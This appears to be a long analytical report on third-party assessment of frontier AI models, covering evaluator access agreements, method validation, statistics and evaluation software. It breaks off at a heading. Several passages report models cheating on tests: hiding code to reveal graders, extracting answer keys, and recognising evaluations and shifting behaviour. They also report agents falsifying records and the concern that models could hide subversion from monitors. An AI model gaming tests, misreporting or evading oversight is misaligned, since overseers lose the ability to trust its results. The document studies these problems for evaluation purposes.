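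OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned repairs. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report.

The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. To read every transcript during their six days on site, the three of them would each have had to read about 72 a day, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

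They also disclosed that, while drafting, they worried their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the disclosure is direct evidence that access granted as a favour influences what assessors write, even when they take no money. METR wants such investigations to become routine and, according to The Decoder, has called on companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

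### The September pledges and the five conditions

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow down, and pledged to let outside evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but warned against letting a few organisations control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

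Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They set five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company and keep editorial control.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they are free to explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
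3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
4. The company can't retaliate against unflattering work, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluators' funding survives it.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

The signatories define the fifth condition as giving assessors the same access to relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, except for access to customers' data. The condition also includes candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

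On the same day, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises access "comparable to an employee's", so that evaluators can watch models develop in training, follow decisions about the models and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the project. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to work with other developers.

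Accenture seems not to meet the first condition, which rules out other significant business with frontier developers. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

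OpenAI dismissed three researchers around the beginning of October, before it had signed any agreement with embedded assessors. One, Tomek Korbak, had been its main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. The other two, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, worked on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.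 According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three researchers wrote in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues into silence.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company wrote in a statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It denied that it fired them for raising safety concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had earlier accused them of passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. The Free Press Journal's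 *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the reports identified neither the information nor the organisation.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. But under either account, an employee whose job is to help an assessor can be dismissed over what they tell the assessor. Other employees will reasonably say less unless they know in advance what they may discuss.

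### The four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November. It presented them as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi pointed out that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Systems opened | Contact with staff |
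|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training code and data, reasoning from training runs, monitoring records | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors is planned | Not reported | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Not among the items listed for METR |
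| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Not reported | Models and safety documents OpenAI has approved | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not reported | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo has the most detailed terms. Its six researchers can see the reasoning and rewards from relevant reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by earning rewards for successful attempts. This is the right evidence for assessing the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. The access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers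 to assess AI safety*. Apollo will struggle to enforce that last condition because it can't judge OpenAI's reason for withholding a document without seeing the document.

METR has more freedom to choose what to look for and how, but within a smaller area, a single training run. In October it had proposed a broader scope, with access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

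Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than assurance. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The accountants' rules in the first section require an assurance engagement to have intended users besides the developer, and Goodfire's probably does not.

All four assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. OpenAI's embedded assessors will therefore not check a claim that a model gives no serious help in making a biological weapon.

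The Straits Times reported that Anthropic said in September it was in talks with METR, which would take part in some of the embedded evaluation at Anthropic using its own funding. METR is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Google, Meta and the other companies that signed the White House accord could perhaps keep their pledge with an ordinary outside test before release.

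### Is it employee-level access?

Critics disputed this within a day. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's September promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

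OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and help establish best practices. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. They also have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

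The reply is true but incomplete. Anthropic had made the same point about standards two months earlier, but Altman did not need an industry standard to know what his own employees can see. The open letter had also offered a usable definition in September, and OpenAI's terms allow much less contact with staff than that definition calls for.

The critics' phrase also has a weakness, because employees differ enormously in what they can access. A new engineer with Slack might see less of a training run than METR will. METR's version, an employee who studies similar questions, is better because it gives an assessor a specific kind of employee to compare its own access with. Slack access might still be worth having, since staff often mention a problem there before anyone writes a formal report. But Slack also contains a lot of material unrelated to safety, and OpenAI could reasonably offer a search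 of selected channels instead. As thezvi points out, nobody was forcing the company to provide any access. The four agreements together provide deeper access than the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared in the same month as the pledges and asks how to make sure that the results of such access are useful. The Hugging Face investigation shows why access is not evidence. The investigators had the raw transcripts but found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those they checked, so somebody also had to establish that the records were true. Even in the June evaluation, METR's measurement depended heavily on how it chose to analyse the results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the test's specific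 settings, a difficulty that more access to the same test would not remove.

A developer could therefore grant impressive access and get an uninformative report. It could also use the access as publicity before anyone has found anything. A standard would have to start from the claim and work back to the evidence. The EU's Code of Practice already commits developers to "sufficient access, information, time and resources" for outside evaluators, but Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. To settle it, a standard would have to specify at least the following:

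- **The minimum for each type of claim.** A claim about internal use might require every log from a stated period, or a random sample that the assessor draws.
- **The employee for comparison.** The developer names a role, such as the lead investigator of safety incidents, and lists any system that this person can open and the assessor can't.
- **Completeness.** The developer signs an inventory of the relevant records, including those it withholds, so that the assessor can tell a missing file from one that never existed.
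- **Time and computing power.** The assessor needs enough of both to examine what it receives, and a right to return when its first draft exposes a gap.
- **Refusals.** The standard lists the permitted reasons, sets a deadline for answering a request, and gives disputes to someone outside the company.
- **Conversations with staff.** Employees know in writing which subjects they may discuss without permission, and the company can't punish them for staying within that list.
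- **Security.** The controls match the depth of access, so that an assessor with a customer account does not face the same restrictions as one that can copy the weights.

The rule on conversations would be among the easiest to adopt, since it requires no new science and does not expose model weights. It would also have given both sides at OpenAI a text to cite in October.

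## Validating evaluation methods

An assessor with the model, the logs and the staff's cooperation can still run a test that measures the wrong thing. Method validation determines whether a test result supports a claim, counts against it or has no bearing on it. For example, if a model answers 60% of a set of multiple-choice virology questions correctly, validation is needed to tell which of these applies to the claim that the model gives no serious help in making a biological weapon.

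### What an assessor has to establish

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability named in the claim. Multiple-choice questions mostly measure recall, but a beginner in a laboratory needs somebody to explain why an experiment failed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, completed *Best Practice* in July 2026. It asks evaluators to define the ability precisely before they start, list what the definition leaves out and measure the ability's parts separately.

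The result also has to be repeatable, so that the same team gets much the same score a second time. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, gave noisy results over ten runs. Reproducibility is stricter, because a different team has to get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

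A low score is evidence of low ability only if the testers seriously tried to elicit that ability, so an assessor should record what they tried and, ideally, show that more effort had stopped raising the score. The assessor should also report a range for the result, since a single figure doesn't show how much of it could be due to chance.

The last requirement is a link from the score to real harm. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta, which tested whether its model Llama 3 complied with requests for harmful content. The tests did not account for users removing the model's safeguards, which they can do cheaply with further training. Meta may have measured the refusals accurately, but the result was a poor guide to what a determined user could do.

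### Ten runs on a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In 2026 AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a cyber range. The earlier checkpoint completed the range in three of ten runs and the later one in six of ten, so the model's ability seems to have doubled.

The Wilson interval shows how much confidence ten runs can support. If p is the share of successes, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

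(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For three successes this gives 35.6% plus or minus 24.8 points, or about 11% to 60%. For six it gives 57.2% plus or minus 26.0 points, or about 31% to 83%. (The simpler textbook formula works badly for so few runs. After ten failures it would put the success rate at exactly zero with no margin of error, while Wilson's upper limit would be 28%.)

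The two intervals overlap from 31% to 60%, so both checkpoints could have the same true success rate. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the twenty runs, a gap of three or more between the checkpoints would appear about 37% of the time. An assessor would need around 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. The later checkpoint may well be better, but these runs are weak evidence of it.

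They are much stronger evidence that the earlier checkpoint was already capable of the attack. A single success shows that a model can do something, and even at the lower limit of 11%, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. A developer whose threshold was "can complete the range" would have had its answer from the first ten runs. If the threshold was a 50% success rate, the developer would still not know whether either checkpoint met it.

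The intervals cover only chance variation in the results on this range, with these tools and this much elicitation. They don't show how the model would perform on a different network or against people trying to stop it.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

Testing a safeguard is harder in one respect, because the acceptable failure rate may be so low that the assessor hopes to see no failures. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for the calculation that gave 299 testers for a 1% limit on Anthropic's safeguards. After n independent trials without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate, p, is below about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one of them fails.

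Someone also has to check that the trials contained no failures. At ten minutes each, checking 30,000 trials would take one person 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half years of work. Most assessors would use another AI model as the judge instead. If that judge misses half of the failures, the assessor needs 60,000 trials to support the same claim.

A test that differs from ordinary use can miss failures even if the judge is perfect. Suppose a coding agent encounters a lost password in 1% of its real tasks, breaks the rules in 5% of those, and never breaks them otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit. A test with no lost passwords would not reveal these failures, even after a million trials.

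The trials may also not be independent. An assessor might reach 30,000 trials by running 300 scenarios 100 times each. If the outcome depends mainly on the scenario, this is closer to 300 trials than to 30,000, and the result supports a limit of about 1%.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then got three very different estimates from the same runs:

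| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model can do within the rules, but may understate that ability if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved legitimately. Counting it as success makes sense if the danger is a model that achieves its goals by any means, although finding a flaw in a test doesn't show that a model can do 270 hours of engineering. Leaving the attempts out avoids having to score them, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR needed most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

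METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. That inference was reasonable, but it made an outside assessment depend partly on the developer's figures. Assessors could at least decide how to treat cheating before they see the results, and publish the alternatives as METR did.

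### When the answer key is wrong

SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can add features to real software projects. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, because models had seen parts of the older SWE-bench Verified in training. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

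An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the software then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the total) to be broken. A separate review, in which five experienced engineers checked each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher.

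Some of the faults make models look worse than they are. For example, a hidden test may require the code to be written in a way that isn't specified in the instructions. Others make models look better, because the tests check too little and an incomplete solution passes. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the higher rate is about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Some of those solutions may have been correct, but the score doesn't show how many.

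The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4 despite the test's faults. Reproducing a score is weak evidence that a test is valid, because two teams that use the same faulty answer key will agree with each other. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found a different fault by looking at how models reached their answers. It dropped the test after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

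SWE-bench Pro is not a test of catastrophic risk, but OpenAI says evaluation results inform its decisions under its safety framework. Tests of dangerous abilities may have similar faults that are harder to find because fewer people can see the questions.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, occurs in Chinese as well as American models. The research lab Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) adds that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

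In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how well coding agents at OpenAI respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the obvious worry, which is that models behave better in tests than in use. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

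A model's performance depended on what it thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which they told models about the test. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

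The study covers one kind of behaviour in six of the company's own models, and the match between test cases and real cases is approximate. But its results mean that an assessor can't correct for models' awareness of being tested by assuming that every model behaves better in tests. The error can go either way, and its size varies from model to model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, notes that the models with higher test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they misbehave.

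*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that found the more familiar pattern, in which a model cheats less when told it is being tested. peralice put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. This does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. peralice calls the work very tentative.

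Fable 5.2 also had a cheating rate of about zero in most of the other environments, so it looked very honest. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. An assessor who used only the purpose-built environments would have reported a large improvement that may not carry over to real work.

More realistic tests help for a while, but OpenAI warns that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can recognize even simulations built from real conversations if a simulated tool returns inconsistent answers. Assessors therefore have to repeat the comparison with real use for each new model, and they need the developer's logs to do it.

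### The Network's guidance, step by step

The Network's document covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. The evaluator first defines the purpose of the test and the ability to be measured. The evaluator then looks for an existing benchmark, reads some of the questions, and checks whether they are too easy for current models or have leaked into training data. The evaluator should also have a comparison figure, such as how well people do on the same questions, because a score of 10% means nothing on its own.

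Evaluators must grade every model the same way, but they can use different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another and lower its score. They may adjust prompts and settings to bring out a model's ability, but only on questions that do not count towards the final result. The Network calls adjusting them on scored questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

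The Network suggests using two to five questions for initial exploration, 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Catastrophic-risk testing often uses small sets of long tasks, so this split leaves few for the final score. With 50 tasks, an evaluator might use 3 for exploration and 35 for tuning, which leaves 12. If a model solved 6 of those 12, the Wilson interval for its success rate would be about 25% to 75%. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with few tasks would do better to write more of them than to follow the split.

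The evaluator should run each question several times, report a margin of error and keep complete logs. People should grade a sample of the answers to check any AI judge. They should also read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, to look for cheating, misunderstood instructions and signs of evaluation awareness. The evaluator should report any output that mentions being in a test, but the lack of such output doesn't prove that the model is unaware of the test. The Network also recommends comparing results with the developer's published scores, since a large difference may mean that the evaluator is running a degraded copy of the model. This is a sensible way to find faults, as long as nobody adjusts the test just to make the scores match.

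All this is good practice, but the document excludes most of what assessors of catastrophic risk do. It does not cover tests of agents, safeguards, a model's tendencies or the help a model gives people, and it does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. The Network chose automated evaluations partly because new assessors will probably start with them. AISI says the Network will give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

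### CAISI's guidance on benchmarks

The Network built on a draft from CAISI, part of NIST. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST opened the draft, NIST AI 800-2, to public comment from January to the end of March 2026. The guidance is voluntary and written mainly for technical staff. Its three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting results. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals, protection against cheating and suitably qualified claims.

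A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics. A model that answers 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 answers but has still faced only 100 questions, and a different 100 might have been harder. The report uses generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and separate the variation between questions from other variation. They can then estimate how well the AI model would do on the wider population of similar questions. NIST tried the approach on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, and found that it often quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

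These methods assume that the questions are a fair sample of what matters. More precise statistics on a virology quiz would still measure only performance on the quiz. NIST is also starting to test models on data they can't have seen, which deals with leaked questions. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, that programme will begin with models that process images and text.

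### From test scores to pathways of harm

Probabilistic risk assessment is meant to relate an evaluation score to the risk of a catastrophe, which the score alone does not measure. Nuclear engineers use it to trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core and to estimate the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies the idea to general-purpose AI.

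The assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's features, such as its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, so that they consider more than the best-known dangers. They trace how each feature could lead to harm in society. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

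A simple version for cyberattacks shows why this is useful. All the numbers here are invented except the range result for the earlier Mythos checkpoint:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious groups that try to use the model each year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a group gets past the safeguards | 10% | 100% |
| Chance that the model completes the intrusion | 11% | 60% |
| Chance that defenders fail to stop it | 1% | 10% |
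| Chance that the damage is catastrophic | 1% | 10% |

Multiplying the low estimates gives about 0.00001 catastrophes a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 0.06, about 5,500 times as many. Uncertainty in the cyber test accounts for a factor of only 5.5, while the other steps account for a factor of 1,000. An assessor with money for more work should therefore study safeguards and defenders before paying for another hundred runs on the range.

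The multiplication also treats the steps as independent, which may be wrong. The groups that get past the safeguards are probably the more skilled ones, so they may also be better at avoiding defenders, in which case the result would understate the risk. If an assessor writes the steps down, critics can dispute specific points.

Wisakanto and colleagues explain why risk is harder to estimate for AI than for a power plant. Engineers can estimate a plant's risk by combining the known failure rates of its pumps and valves, but a neural network doesn't divide into such parts. It can also fail in new ways, and its developer may retrain it within a month. The estimates therefore depend heavily on judgement. One way to validate them would be to give two teams the same evidence and check whether they chose the same bands.

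### Testing the audit procedure

Validation applies to interviews and document reviews as well as to tests of models. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built an assurance procedure at Carnegie Mellon University and tried it out. The procedure assigns responsibilities for each stage of a system's life, includes interview questions for everyone from executives to the people affected, and grades both the process and the results on a four-level scale. It ends with a report that includes recommendations. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, sponsored the centre that funded the work.

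Two of the researchers applied the procedure to a tool for tagging business documents at a large company, where they interviewed four people. They revised the procedure and then applied it to a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, where they interviewed seven. One problem the interviews revealed was that the company had built its tool partly because executives wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Another was that an end-user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people later on but had no way to find out.

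Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance then heard a ten-minute presentation and gave their opinions. Most found the framework sound and thought professionals could learn it easily. Three warned of possible errors, for example because assessors' judgements might differ, and one said the framework suited general-purpose AI less well.

Kim and colleagues call this evidence exploratory. They tested their own procedure, one of the two systems was already out of service, and they did not collect data on how either system performed. The pilots show that the procedure can find problems, but not how many it misses or whether a different team would find the same ones. They think a full test would apply the procedure to randomly chosen systems over several years and check whether those systems improved more than others. The pollution trial in Gujarat did something similar for factory audits.

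A cheaper first step would be to plant known faults in a realistic set of company records and have several teams audit it. If the teams found between 6 and 17 of 20 faults, whether a developer got a clean report would depend largely on which team audited it. Most procedures receive less testing than the early testing at Carnegie Mellon. Kim and colleagues cite a review which found that about two thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

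### Evidence for biological, cyber and loss-of-control tests

The link between written answers on biological tests and laboratory work is not well established. The most direct evidence would come from a human uplift study, in which one group uses the model and another uses ordinary sources such as an internet search. The Network's guidance leaves these studies out, refers readers to suggestions from RAND, and contains no validation data for any biological test. The tests are also hard for outsiders to check because evaluators have good reason to keep dangerous test material secret, as Canada's institute argues in a paper that AISI summarises.

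Cyber tests are easier to validate because software can often confirm whether an attack worked, and assessors can repeat it on the same simulated network. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that models' hacking ability carries over to at least some real systems. The weaknesses are small numbers of runs, cheating, and tests that become too easy as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke the British government's hardest cyber test in five hours, according to a headline in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, so the Mythos results may already be out of date. There is also much less evidence about how scores on simulated networks relate to the damage a model could do against an alert defender.

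To assess the risk of loss of control, an assessor has to measure both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Time horizons were meant to help measure capabilities, but became unreliable just as models became more capable. The best evidence on measuring tendencies is Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use, which supports rankings more than estimates of how often a behaviour occurs. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records, but the searches don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

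METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out. One claim Apollo is assessing inside OpenAI is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Unless that is true, a clean record could mean either that a model is safer or that it hides its misbehaviour better.

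## Checking the tools that assessors use

A sound method can still give a wrong answer if the software that runs it is faulty or badly set up. An assessment depends on a series of tools, from the list of tasks to the format of the final report.

AISI has publicly documented the tools it uses for testing. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations, and on 18 June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook on the infrastructure around a test. The Playbook covers five layers. The Evaluate layer is the testing framework itself, and the Isolate layer keeps untrusted code away from other systems. The Connect layer sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that AISI can audit the calls and control their cost. The Run layer gives each researcher a machine, data and computing power, and the Scale layer provides enough hardware to host the largest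 open-weight models.

### What goes in and what comes out

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | A fault that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | Expert knowledge of the risk | Prompts with target answers or grading guidance | The target answer is wrong |
| Secure access system | Requests to the developer's model | The model's replies and a record of each call | The replies come from a degraded copy |
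| Harness | Prompts, model, settings and software tools | The model's actions and final answer | The model loses track of its earlier work |
| Isolated environment | Commands the model wants to run | The results of those commands | A connection to the internet is open |
| Grader | The final answer and the target | A score for each task | Wrong answers pass |
| Log analysis | Complete logs of the runs | Suspicious runs and corrected scores | Cheating goes unnoticed |
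| Reporting format | Scores and settings | A record that outsiders can compare | A setting that mattered is missing |

The beginner's example in AISI's *Inspect* shows that even a simple score can depend on the prompts, a self-criticism step and the grader as well as on the model being tested. The model reads a short story in which Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and is asked where she will look for it. The target answer is "pantry". The harness prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer and asks it to criticise that answer. A grader model then compares the final text with the target.

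If the model can run code, Inspect runs outside the isolated environment, or sandbox, and sends in the commands the model requests. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation by which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and what the model can reach over a network. A sandbox can protect the computer well but do little to limit network access, which mattered a great deal in the summer of 2026.

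Every run leaves a log with the model, the settings, any errors, and each task with its answer and score. According to AISI's *Log Files*, if someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old score and can record who changed it and why. This helps an auditor, but a dishonest assessor could bypass it by altering the log directly. An assessor could make later changes detectable by giving an outsider a digital fingerprint of each log on the day of the run. An auditor who retries a test from someone else's log runs code that the log names, so AISI advises people to retry only logs they trust.

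Many other assessors use Inspect. METR built its own platform on it, and Apollo Research dropped its in-house framework for Inspect after a three-month trial. Transluce's *Inspect* describes a converter that loads Inspect's logs into Docent, Transluce's analysis tool. Inspect has more than 240 contributors, so somebody will probably notice most serious faults eventually. Until then, one fault could affect reports from half the field, and METR and AISI could agree on the same wrong score.

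### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, made by ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the model on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on the other.

The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. These features keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the conversation when it gets too long.

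The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, with 62.7% from the maximum and 99.9% from a lower one called "high". With both harnesses at maximum, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and with both at "high", they were 54.8% and 99.9%. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

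OpenAI had already found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A developer has an interest in blaming the tester for a low score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's finding.

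The right harness depends on the claim being tested. ARC Prize wants to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and the Standard harness does that. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an assessor needs the harness that gets the best performance from the model, because an attacker would not choose the worse one. An assessor who had tested hacking skill on something like the Standard harness could have reported a large safety margin that did not exist. The Provider Adapter gets better results, but it preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. An assessor in the same position would lose some of the best evidence of cheating.

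TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that press reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness is still huge, but it is 37 points smaller than the one reported.

### What a report has to record

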